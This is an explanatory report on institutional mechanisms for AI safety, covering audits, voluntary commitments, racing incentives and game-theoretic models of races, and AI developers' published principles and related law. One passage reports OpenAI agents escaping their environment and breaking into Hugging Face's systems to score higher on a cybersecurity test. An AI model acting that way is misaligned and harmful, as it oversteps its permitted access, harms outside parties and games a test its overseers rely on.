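# Institutional mechanisms for responsible AI development: incentives, organisational goals and information exchange between developers

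## What counts as an institutional mechanism

Institutional mechanisms in AI development are standing arrangements of rules, roles or relationships that change what developers stand to gain or lose by their choices, or what others can see of their conduct. Candidates include a code of ethics, a pledge that rival companies sign together, an ownership rule that limits what shareholders can demand, a committee that can stop a release, and a channel through which competitors warn each other of danger. A mechanism matters if it makes a company act differently from how it otherwise would have. Companies adopt mechanisms for many reasons, including good publicity, so the existence of a pledge or a committee is weak evidence of care.

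### The developers and the view from outside

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets the threshold at performance no more than a year behind the state of the art. The companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments from September 2026, roughly match this group ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general). *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. However, Nvidia is chiefly a chipmaker, and the list does not include Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba.

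Anthropic acknowledges in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that "the world can't see what's going on inside AI labs". In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) gave 13 companies scores out of 100 for what they disclose about their main models. The average was about 40, down from 58 a year earlier. Some of that fall may be because the team had rewritten its indicators and added new companies. But some companies did disclose less. For example, AI21 Labs published its training compute and energy use in 2024 and withheld both in 2025.

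The findings on testing are the most awkward for anyone trying to judge how careful a developer is. Companies publish many test results, but often without enough detail for anyone else to repeat the tests. None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests, so readers can't tell whether a model had already seen the questions.

Some of the secrecy is reasonable. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that some safety information would help malicious actors and that some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. The same concerns can limit what outside assessors publish. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic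 redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers move faster. METR remained free to publish its top-level conclusions about risk and to disclose that redactions had taken place. Relying on METR's word is an improvement on relying on Anthropic's, but readers still cannot check the redacted evidence. Brundage and colleagues observe that assessors' access typically depends on one-off contracts that the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

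### The definition of 2020

The definition comes from *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), an earlier paper by an overlapping group of researchers. The paper starts by criticising the ethics principles that technology companies were then publishing in large numbers, because the principles were not binding and people outside a company could rarely tell whether it followed them. It points out that passengers trust an aeroplane because of the technologies, norms, laws and institutions that support its safety, rather than the manufacturer's publicity.

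The paper proposes three kinds of mechanism for backing up a developer's claims with evidence. Software mechanisms concern particular AI systems and their properties. One example is an audit trail, which records how people built and used a system. Hardware mechanisms concern physical computing resources, such as precise measurement of how much computing power a lab's project used. Institutional mechanisms concern values, incentives and accountability. They "shape or clarify the incentives" of the people who develop AI, make those people's behaviour more transparent, or enable others to hold them to account. The paper treats institutional mechanisms as foundational because people are ultimately responsible for what AI development produces.

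Brundage and colleagues singled out four institutional mechanisms in 2020:

- Third-party auditing, in which an independent body gets privileged access to private information and checks whether a developer's claims are accurate.
- Red teaming, in which people take an attacker's point of view and look for flaws in a system or an organisation.
- Bias and safety bounties, which pay unaffiliated people for finding problems, as software companies already pay for security bugs.
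- Incident sharing, in which developers publish or pool cases where a system caused harm or could have done so.

The 2020 recommendation on auditing was only for a task force to research the options. Practice has since gone further. OpenAI has supported independent testing of early model versions since GPT-4. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team employee-like access. OpenAI followed in November with four outside assessors (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*), but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that chief executive Sam Altman had said he would grant. The six signatories of the White House accord have also agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, but *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*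 (Stan, 2026) notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

### Three routes to different conduct

An arrangement can change how a company or its staff behave by changing what they want, what they are rewarded or punished for, or what others know about them.

A company's own goals come first because they need no enforcement. If a company recruits people who care about safety and gives them authority, a manager may hold back a model she has doubts about, even if nobody threatens her with a penalty. Outsiders can hardly observe this, because a company that wants to be careful will publish much the same documents as one that only wants to look careful.

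Institutional mechanisms include rewards and punishments. Brundage and colleagues mention the Windfall Clause, a proposal under which AI firms would commit in advance to giving away a large share of any extremely large profits. They reason that developers might have less cause to race if each stood to benefit from the others' success. Internal review, in which people inside a company must examine research or a release and may block it, also counts, provided the power to block is real. Teams that know they may lose their launch date have a reason to test early, which they would lack if reviewers always approved.

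The third route, knowledge, covers the largest group of arrangements. An audit informs outsiders. In a peer inspection, staff from other firms in the same industry examine a company's operations. Information sharing is the voluntary exchange of facts about threats, weaknesses or dangerous capabilities, usually before any harm occurs. Incident reporting gives notice of a harmful event or near miss afterwards, usually to an authority or a neutral body. Sometimes one disclosure prompts another. OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a raw model predicts text. Kaplan (2026) responded by releasing Anthropic's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, while remarking that labs rarely share such data.

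But knowledge has an effect only when somebody acts on it. A customer might leave, an insurer might raise the premium, or a rival might see that nobody is cutting corners and decide not to start. The transparency scores show how weak that reaction can be. Five of the companies that Wan and colleagues scored (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and all five landed in the middle of the table. Wan and colleagues suggest that big developers want to avoid a humiliating rank but gain little from a high one. Five scores cannot prove this, but it is consistent with the top of the table, where the three most open companies all sell mainly to businesses, which have the means to ask questions before signing.

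Red teaming does not fit the scheme well. The company itself is the first to learn about any flaws, and its response depends on its goals and on the consequences of ignoring the flaws.

### Where law and engineering begin

In 2020, Brundage and colleagues defined institutions broadly enough to include laws, courts and regulators, and gave the European Union's data protection regulation as an example of something that shifts developers' incentives. A narrower definition is more useful for finding out what companies do when nobody forces them. It includes only mechanisms that need the company's consent at some point, which excludes laws because they penalise companies that break them whether or not those companies ever agreed to them.

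A voluntary arrangement can still bind those who join it. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute, a voluntary body, obliges members whose patents are essential to a standard to license them on fair terms, and a member that refuses may face a claim for breach of contract. The White House accord is a different kind of borderline case. It carries a government's name, but its pledges remain voluntary and have less force than a contract, so a signatory that misses the December deadline only breaks a promise. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reported the accord as a decision to stay with self-regulation.

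Technical safeguards are a separate category because they act on the model, for example by training it to refuse requests for help with a weapon or by filtering out such answers. Institutional mechanisms act on the people who decide whether to build the filter, how hard to test it, and whether to ship without it. A safety framework, the document in which a developer states which model capabilities trigger which safeguards, combines the two. The safeguards are technical, but the promise to apply them is institutional and depends on managers to keep it.

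### How voluntary schemes go wrong

Suppose the restaurant owners on a street, tired of rumours about food poisoning, write a hygiene code and give a window sticker to every kitchen that signs it. This is self-regulation, meaning rules that firms set and apply to themselves, alone or through an industry body. If the city can fine or close a dirty kitchen when the code fails, the scheme also has a regulatory backstop.

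When diners judge a street of restaurants as a whole, every owner gains if all the kitchens are clean, but each owner saves money by cleaning less. This is a collective action problem, and an owner who doesn't clean but still benefits from the street's reputation is free riding. Brundage and colleagues found the same pattern in incident sharing, where a company that publishes its own accident bears all the embarrassment while every other company learns from it. They suggested that a neutral third party could collect the reports and remove the names, so that honest reporting would cause a company less embarrassment.

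Adverse selection concerns who joins a scheme. A restaurant with rats in its kitchen has the most to gain from a hygiene sticker, so its owner will be the first to sign if signing requires nothing. Moral hazard arises after joining, when a kitchen that was spotless at signing grows careless because nobody checks and the sticker stays in the window. An inspection on entry can keep out dirty kitchens, but only repeated inspections, with some chance of losing the sticker, address later decline. An AI developer can change its systems far faster than a restaurant can change its kitchen. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks, and proposes that they lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them stop holding.

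Inspection requires verifiable claims, meaning claims that an outsider can check against evidence. A kitchen that says "Our fridge stays below five degrees, and the log hangs by the door" has made one, whereas "We care about your health" is too vague to test. Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and defence often set out a claim, the evidence for it and the argument connecting the two, which lets a sceptic see what to challenge. In the kitchen's case, the claim is that the food is safe, the evidence is the temperature log, and the argument is that bacteria grow slowly in the cold and that the thermometer is accurate.

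Checks also vary in how much assurance they provide. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes four levels, from audits that rely heavily on what the company chooses to tell the auditor to audits that can rule out serious deception. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues placed the best existing practice at the first level and judged the top two not yet feasible. According to the 2020 paper, some important claims cannot be verified at all.

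### A principle on a website

A company might post "We put safety first" on its website but change nothing else, hiring no auditor, giving no reviewer a veto and leaving every bonus as it was.

Publishing a principle on its website does not change a company's incentives, since nobody loses anything by ignoring it. Outsiders learn what the company says about itself, but not how it tests its models. The principle also hardly sets the company apart, since more than 80 AI organisations had published principles by 2020. Its best chance of having an effect is through what people at the company want. It might attract applicants who believe in it, or give an engineer a line to quote in a tense meeting. Where this happens, the company itself has changed, but how often it happens is an empirical question.

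So none of the three routes is operating on the day the company posts its code. At most, the company has given its critics a standard. Brundage and colleagues see this as the value of such codes, which set out criteria that the developer itself concedes are fair for judging its behaviour. An employee, a journalist or an auditor can later use those criteria to judge the company if the wording is specific enough. "We put safety first" is too vague because it is compatible with any release. If the company had instead written "Outside testers will have every model for two weeks before release", releasing a model without giving it to the testers would break that commitment, and the testers would know.

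## How competition affects a developer's incentive to be careful

Most companies have selfish reasons to sell safe products. Customers avoid dangerous ones, injured people sue, and regulators can fine a company or close it. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, argued that these pressures appear weaker in AI than in other industries, and that rivalry between developers weakens them further. As a result, companies could take less care than any of them would like. The three researchers, all then at OpenAI, were analysing the more pessimistic scenarios rather than making a forecast.

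### Why care may not pay in AI

Responsible development, as Askell and colleagues use the term, means testing a system while building it, studying its social effects before release, and being willing to delay or abandon it. This takes time and money, and sometimes means giving up a profitable product. A company that cares only about profit will develop responsibly only if it gets something in return.

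Customers provide some of the reward for being careful. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a plain-language companion to the paper, points out that people wouldn't pay much for a car without working brakes. But few buyers can judge how safe an AI model is. Even its developers find its failures hard to predict, so an overconfident company may spend too little on safety in good faith. Buyers could wait to see which systems cause accidents, but some accidents may be irreversible.

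Liability has gaps because the victims are often people who never bought the product. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of AI-made intimate images of people who did not consent, which harm the victims but not the developer. Other harms, such as declining trust in what people read online, aren't caused by a single company that people could sue. Since a company can't pay out more than it has, it may also give too little weight to the largest disasters.

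Regulation could fill these gaps, but in 2019 little of it addressed AI. Askell and colleagues expected good rules to be hard to write, because regulators would need detailed technical knowledge, the technology moves fast, and companies can relocate. The United States still relies heavily on voluntary commitments such as the White House accord.

A company that was certain to reach the market first would spend on safety until customers, courts and regulators stopped rewarding further spending. When rivals are close behind, each week of testing also puts first place at risk, and first place may bring scarce chips, researchers, and customers who find it hard to switch. If one company cuts its testing to move faster, its rivals' prospects worsen, which gives them a reason to cut theirs. Once all of them have done so, their competitive positions are roughly the same as if all had been careful,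 but their products are more dangerous.

Drug companies also gain by reaching the market early, yet they don't generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that regulation, liability, self-regulation and market forces have together raised the "bottom" to an acceptable level. If they are right, competition is most harmful where companies face few consequences for carelessness. A mechanism could then work by increasing those consequences, without reducing competition.

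### What makes cooperation more likely

Companies "cooperate" in this argument when they keep up an acceptable level of care, even if they compete on everything else. Askell and colleagues identify five factors that make a company more willing to do so:

- High trust: it is confident that the others will take care too.
- Shared upside: it gains a lot if everyone is careful.
- Low exposure: it loses little if it is careful and the others are not.
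- Low advantage: it gains little by cutting corners while the others take care.
- Shared downside: it loses a lot if nobody takes care, for instance because an accident discredits the whole industry.

OpenAI's companion piece illustrates low exposure with the European Union's rule on lead-free solder. Electronics makers that complied had little to fear from competitors that didn't, because those competitors could no longer sell in the EU. The piece's example of low advantage is the USB connector, because a plug that departs from the standard fits hardly any devices. In both cases, a manufacturer that breaks the rules loses customers. AI has no similar compatibility barrier, because a hastily tested model can run on a customer's computer just as well as a carefully tested one.

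Askell and colleagues derive four strategies from these factors. Developers and others should correct false beliefs about the risks and about how far companies' interests conflict. They should work together on shared research problems, within the limits of security and antitrust law. They should open more of their work to outside scrutiny, preferably in small steps that each side matches, so that nobody risks much at any step. And they should encourage high standards through praise, money, privileges such as early access to new computing hardware, or legal penalties for violators. These strategies are broad, and Askell and colleagues do not specify how large a reward or penalty would have to be.

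### A worked example with two firms

In a simple example with purely illustrative numbers, two firms each choose between care and haste. If both take care, each earns 3. If only one is hasty, it reaches customers first and earns 4, while its careful rival earns 1. If both are hasty, neither gets ahead and each earns 2.

| | Rival takes care | Rival is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm takes care** | Firm 3, rival 3 | Firm 1, rival 4 |
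| **Firm is hasty** | Firm 4, rival 1 | Firm 2, rival 2 |

A firm earns 1 more by being hasty than by being careful, whether its rival is careful (4 instead of 3) or hasty (2 instead of 1). Both firms therefore choose haste and earn 2 each, although they would have earned 3 each if both had been careful.

Suppose that a firm's haste also adds a chance *q* of an accident that costs each firm *L*, perhaps because customers desert the whole industry. And suppose that somebody detects haste with chance *d* and imposes a penalty *F*. Care then pays when

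*qL* + *dF* > *g*

With *q* = 0.05 and *L* = 10, the expected loss from an accident is 0.5. Without a penalty, a firm still does better by being hasty. Both firms are now worse off than before, because each bears the risk created by both and expects only 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1. If an auditor has an even chance of catching haste (*d* = 0.5) and the penalty is 1.2, then *dF* = 0.6 and the left-hand side is 1.1, which is just enough to make care the better choice.

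Each kind of mechanism works on a different part of this condition. Some lower *g*, and the rest are meant to raise a term on the left.

| Term | Mechanisms meant to change it |
|---|---|
| *g*, the gain from haste | Profit-sharing pledges, ownership rules and pay that reward speed less, and shared safety tools that make care cheaper (all lower *g*) |
| *q*, the added chance of an accident as the firm estimates it | Information sharing and incident reports, where firms underestimate the danger |
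| *L*, the firm's own loss from an accident | Liability, insurance terms, customers who leave |
| *d*, the chance of detection | Audits, peer inspection, internal review, protection for whistleblowers |
| *F*, the penalty | A blocked release, damages for breach of contract, expulsion from an industry body, fines from a regulatory backstop |

The expected penalty for haste is *d* × *F*, so detection and penalties deter haste only when combined. An audit that catches half of all cases but carries no penalty adds 0.5 × 0 = 0 to the incentive to be careful. If the auditor catches only one case in ten, the penalty must exceed 5 for the company to do better by being careful.

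The condition does not include harm to outsiders. If the accident also cost the public 1,000, a firm's haste would impose an expected loss of 50 on other people without changing the firm's own calculation. Liability can add part of that harm to *L*, and managers who care about the public may take some of it into account.

Trust doesn't help in this example either. A firm gains 1 from haste whatever its rival does, so it would be hasty even if it were certain that its rival would be careful. That changes if haste against a careful rival yields less than care does, say 2.5 instead of 4. A firm that expects its rival to take care with probability *p* then gets 3*p* + (1 − *p*) from care and 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*) from haste, so care is the better choice when *p* is above two-thirds. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, and firms in one need reassurance about each other more than they need punishment.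 Repetition also helps, because a rival can retaliate later against a hasty firm. Askell and colleagues warn that one-off games like these make cooperation look harder than it is.

### A race in which knowledge is dangerous

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, found that trying to reassure firms by showing them more of what their rivals are doing could backfire. In their model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

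A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's "enmity" towards its rival. When *e* is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The parameter *μ* measures how much skill matters to winning. Skill mostly decides the race when *μ* is large, but a team can gain a lot by cutting corners when it is small.

Suppose every developer knows the others' capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. The runner-up can overtake by cutting its safety level to just below *s* − Δ, where *s* is the leader's safety level, and its expected payoff is then about *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). The two payoffs are equal when *s* = Δ/*e*, so a leader that chooses a higher safety level than this gives the runner-up a reason to overtake. A leader with a narrow lead therefore takes hardly any precautions.

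When each team knows only its own capability, a strong team can be careful because it will probably win anyway. The danger comes from a weak team winning, which happens only if all the others are weak too. When teams don't know even their own capability, each assumes it has an average chance of winning, which in many cases makes it less willing to take risks with safety.

For two teams with *e* = 1 and *μ* = 2, the formulas give a disaster probability of zero when no team knows any team's capability, 33% when each team knows only its own, and 42% when all capabilities are public. With five teams, the figures are 60%, 67% and 67%. Armstrong and colleagues called this an information hazard, but they found an exception when enmity is low and skill matters less. With two teams, *e* = 0.5 and *μ* = 1, the risk is 56% if capabilities are private and 42% if they are public. They also noted that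 secrecy can make it harder to build trust, which their model leaves out.

### What later models say about information

The 2013 result depends on the assumption that the competitor with the top score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, generalised the model so that luck also affects who wins. They call a race more "decisive" the more a performance lead raises the chance of winning. In a race that is not very decisive, sacrificing safety raises a competitor's chance of winning only slightly, so competitors sacrifice less of it.

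Public information has two opposite effects. Competitors who learn that they are far apart become more careful, while those who learn that they are close cut their precautions. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the second effect outweighs the first only in highly decisive races. In the case they plot, public information is safer than secrecy until decisiveness reaches 6, when it becomes riskier. At that level, giving up a tenth of the safety scale would raise an evenly matched competitor's chance of winning from 50% to about 65%.

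One part of the older result still holds. Competitors who know nobody's capability, not even their own, are never in more danger than those who know only their own. This has little practical use, because no company will agree to give up knowledge of its own capability.

The model describes two states racing for a military technology, so it applies only loosely to companies. Its historical cases illustrate its reasoning but cannot test it. In the late 1950s, for instance, the Soviet Union exaggerated its stock of long-range missiles. The United States could not check the claim, believed it was behind, and built faster. By 1961 it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. An extension of the model, in which the loser's precautions also affect the risk of disaster, may fit AI better. This could happen when several competitors test or release their own versions, and it reduces everyone's incentive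 to take care.

In all these models the competitors choose only once. Real developers can watch each other and respond, which changes how information affects their choices. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance until they stop for good, with progress raising the risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and the danger eventually outweighs the gain from getting further ahead, neither will go beyond a certain point, because a firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and stop too. If firms are slow enough to learn that a rival has stopped, it can be rational for both to race until disaster strikes.

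In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model firms that can slow down and speed up again, and reach a similar conclusion. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a while before releasing them, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

The effect of sharing information therefore depends on what the information is about. A company that learns a rival is level may be tempted to cut corners, whereas one that learns promptly that a rival has slowed can more safely slow as well. These models support an arrangement for verifying restraint more strongly than one that only publishes capability scores. However, faster detection does not always help. In *Racing to Ruin*, it also reduces what a firm loses by waiting for the other to stop first. When firms trust each other only moderately, an improvement in detection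 can eliminate the outcome in which both stop at once, and only a further improvement restores it.

Experimental evidence on how people behave in such contests is limited. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) linked unsafe choices to a player's position in the race and to the opponent's behaviour. These findings came from exploratory analysis rather than preregistered hypotheses. The race was also short, and it tested how players respond to risks to themselves, not to others.

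### How developers describe the pressure

Developers' accounts suggest that they see something like a stag hunt, a game in which each player prefers to cooperate if the others will too. Fudenberg and Koh recount that an interviewer at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 asked Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he would prefer that as well, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement".

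Others said similar things over the summer. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading labs, including senior executives, asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that became necessary (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's Sam Altman said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warned of a race to the bottom "spurred by commercial incentives" and called for a slower pace.

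The document Anthropic filed in October, before selling shares to the public, is revealing because it told investors what the company expected to do. In Mowshowitz's reading, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Anthropic will not slow down unless the whole industry does, and says it will lose to its rivals unless it automates AI research. Some developers have also made their safety commitments conditional on what competitors do.

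None of this proves that competition is the cause. A company that promises to slow down if everyone else does doesn't have to act on that promise while the others are racing, and the promise gives it a respectable reason to carry on. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei about commercial incentives but points out that Anthropic is winning the race. A leader might welcome an agreement that preserved its lead. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, also looks for a motive in the companies' finances. Even if the promises are self-serving, the executives who make them expect investors and the public to find the competitive pressure believable.

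The same reasoning applies between countries. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes a US Treasury official as saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." An agreement among American companies would not resolve that objection, and Felstead (2026) warns that antitrust law might prevent even a verified pause.

### Customers, false races and executives' values

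Customers punish unreliable products, which Askell and colleagues take into account in their argument. A business that buys a model to answer its customers' questions will drop one that gives wrong answers. But this protects people mainly against faults that hurt the buyer. A customer who wants help with a cyberattack has no reason to drop a model that provides it.

A developer can still suffer a loss when it harms outsiders. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped their intended environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI then paused part of its model development, and according to Axios, Altman described the breach as the first he had experienced "viscerally". The company's own loss *L* was therefore large enough to change its conduct for a time, though it had not been large enough to prevent the accident.

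The race may also be partly imaginary. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that being first may not be an advantage, since latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. Grace (2026) argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that going fast is not clearly in the racers' own interest. Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn’t Real* that the United States and China are not in a race, and that such a race would not be worth running.

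If they are right, *g* is smaller than developers think, and correcting the mistake might be the easiest safety measure available. But developers act on the race they believe they are in, even if that belief is wrong. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a model in which firms race to build human-level AI once their number passes a critical level, even though achieving it has negative expected value for them. In the model, splitting the same resources among more firms also shifts spending from safety to speed.

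Executives also differ in how much they care about safety. To study a bad case, Askell and colleagues assume that companies seek only profit, but they say they don't find this plausible and worry that describing companies this way could make it true. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that the size of the risk depends heavily on the choices of the people who build AI.

The two-firm example can include such people. Suppose an accident would cause outsiders a loss of 200, and a firm's managers give that a tenth of the weight they give their own losses. This adds 0.05 × 20 = 1 to the expected loss from haste, which, with the 0.5 from before, makes the managers prefer care even without an auditor. But the firm then earns 1 while a hasty rival earns 4, and it may struggle to keep its investors. Its care also does not reduce the risk that the rival creates.

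A developer's doubt about its rival's values can be as harmful as bad values. In one version of the model in *Racing to Ruin*, both firms would rather stop if the other did, but each suspects that the other may be reckless and never stop. If that suspicion is strong enough, both race until disaster strikes, even when neither is reckless.

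## What published statements of values can and cannot bind

A developer that suspects its rivals of recklessness may race even when they are careful, so a careful company benefits from convincing its rivals that it is careful. The easiest way to try is to publish a statement of what it values or what it will refuse to do. Readers learn something from such a statement only if a careless company would lose something by publishing the same statement or by breaking it later.

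### Missions, principles, frameworks and constitutions

A mission is a sentence or two on what an organisation exists to do. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "benefits all of humanity". OpenAI defines AGI as AI that works largely on its own and outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Hardly any decision would plainly violate this mission.

Principles describe how a company means to behave while it pursues its mission. OpenAI's 2018 charter combined broad aims, such as avoiding uses of AI that harm humanity, with at least one specific promise. A safety framework is narrower, since it ties specified capabilities to specified safeguards. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar documents, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund),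 a commentary from the research organisation GovAI.

The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 sets out values for its Claude models, not for the company. Anthropic uses it in training. A developer could train a scrupulously honest model and still mislead the public about its own security. The constitution constrains Anthropic slightly, because under it Claude should refuse clearly unethical requests even from Anthropic. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also includes plans to log the company's development work and search the logs for training that departs from the constitution. But Anthropic writes the constitution, trains Claude on it and can rewrite it, so the company could remove this check.

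### How words could constrain the company that wrote them

Published values might change who applies to work at a company. Amodei says many of Anthropic's recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice. He asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and reports that those companies almost always become "much more interested" in the practice. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) likes the idea but worries that candidates cite a practice to look like a good fit. Other employers would then get a false impression of what recruits care about.

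Employees who joined because of a company's stated values can object or resign when it departs from them. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic over safety concerns, spoke at a protest outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. When such an employee resigns, the company loses a skilled worker but also has one fewer objector on its staff.

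A specific statement also makes it easier for critics to show that a company has broken its word. Williams and Freund argue that Anthropic's old commitment to pause increased the reputational risk of releasing a model without adequate safeguards, because a breach would have attracted scrutiny from the public and possibly from regulators. How much this deters a company depends on how much it cares about such scrutiny.

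In the United States, a company that misleads customers or investors about something that matters to their decisions may face a claim for deception. Courts are reluctant to treat broad statements of values as deceptive. Hewlett-Packard's chief executive resigned in 2010 after breaching the company's ethics code, and shareholders sued, claiming that the company had misled them by promoting the code. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in 2017 because it considered the code aspirational. A precise claim about existing practice, such as "we tested this model for biological risks", is easier to prove false. A promise about the future is harder to challenge if the company meant it at the time and later withdrew it openly.

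### When a law requires the statement

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million) to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and review it every year. The law, signed in September 2025, also bars them from making materially false or misleading statements about their compliance. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

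SB 53 leaves most of a framework's content to the developer. A developer must explain how it sets thresholds and chooses safeguards, but the legislature didn't fix either. The developer may also change its framework if it publishes the new version, with its reasons, within 30 days. The law therefore penalises a company for departing from its own text, which the company can avoid by weakening the text. This also gives lawyers a reason to prefer vague wording. Anthropic keeps a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties, so breaking its more ambitious Responsible Scaling Policy would not automatically break the law. A $1 million penalty is also small for a company that raised $81 billion when it went public in November 2026 (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

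The European Union's rules have more force than California's. The European Commission can find a developer's safety framework inadequate, whereas California mainly requires developers to follow whatever framework they wrote. The EU's AI Act obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and a code of practice from July 2025 describes one way to comply. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter agree to write and follow a safety framework, and to give the EU's AI Office the framework and a report on each model concerned. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must comply with the Act some other way. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the Act set August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

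SB 53 may not last in its present form. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei called it "a hotly debated issue" whether a federal AI law should stop states from making their own rules. Amodei wants federal law mainly to set a minimum that states can exceed.

Williams and Freund say that voluntary frameworks served as a foundation for these laws. This may be the frameworks' most lasting effect, since a statute modelled on a company's policy stays in force even if the company quickly withdraws the policy itself.

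### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its charter, OpenAI expressed concern that the late stages of AGI development might become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It therefore promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years, and OpenAI would work out the details case by case. Years later, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* cited the clause, along with a cap on shareholders' returns, as part of a structure meant to give the company good incentives.

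Few companies have promised so much to a competitor. But OpenAI left itself to judge whether a rival shared its values and how close that rival was to building AGI, so it could go on competing without clearly breaking its promise. It has never announced that a rival met the condition. The promise also constrained OpenAI least in 2018, when few rivals could plausibly have met that condition.

In April 2026 OpenAI published a new set of principles, and Euronews (2026) reported that the company would no longer step aside. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) contains no equivalent of the charter's promise. At most, Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. OpenAI did not formally repeal the old promise, and the charter was still on its website in late June.

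Altman doesn't explain the omission, although the same document promises transparency about "when, how, and why our operating principles change". A post on his personal blog that month may contain the reason. He compared AGI to a "ring of power" and argued for sharing the technology broadly so that nobody holds the ring. On that view, helping a single rival to finish first makes less sense. By November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* was describing commercial competition as driving progress and helping to prevent a concentration of power.

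The changes to OpenAI's mission statement have attracted more attention than they deserve. As a charity, OpenAI must describe its mission in its annual tax return, and the US tax authority can use the description to judge whether it still qualifies for tax exemption. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) compares the returns for 2016 to 2024. In the 2016 return, OpenAI said it wanted to help the world build safe AI, share its plans openly, and remain "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The 2018 return dropped the aim of sharing plans openly. The 2022 return added the word "safely", and the 2024 return cut the statement to one sentence that mentions neither safety nor financial return.

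Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, linked the removal of "safely" to OpenAI's restructuring into a for-profit company. However, "safely" had appeared in only two returns, and the sentence that remained is essentially the mission from the 2018 charter, which never included the word. The deleted words about financial return seem more important, because a company seeking money from investors would have struggled to live up to them.

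### A fifth of the computing power, and no weapons

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and promised to dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured to date to the problem over four years. That amount was less than a fifth of OpenAI's computing power in any later year. If the company's computing power grew tenfold, for example, the promised amount would be 2% of the total. OpenAI also gave no schedule and published no accounts that would let an outsider check whether it kept the promise.

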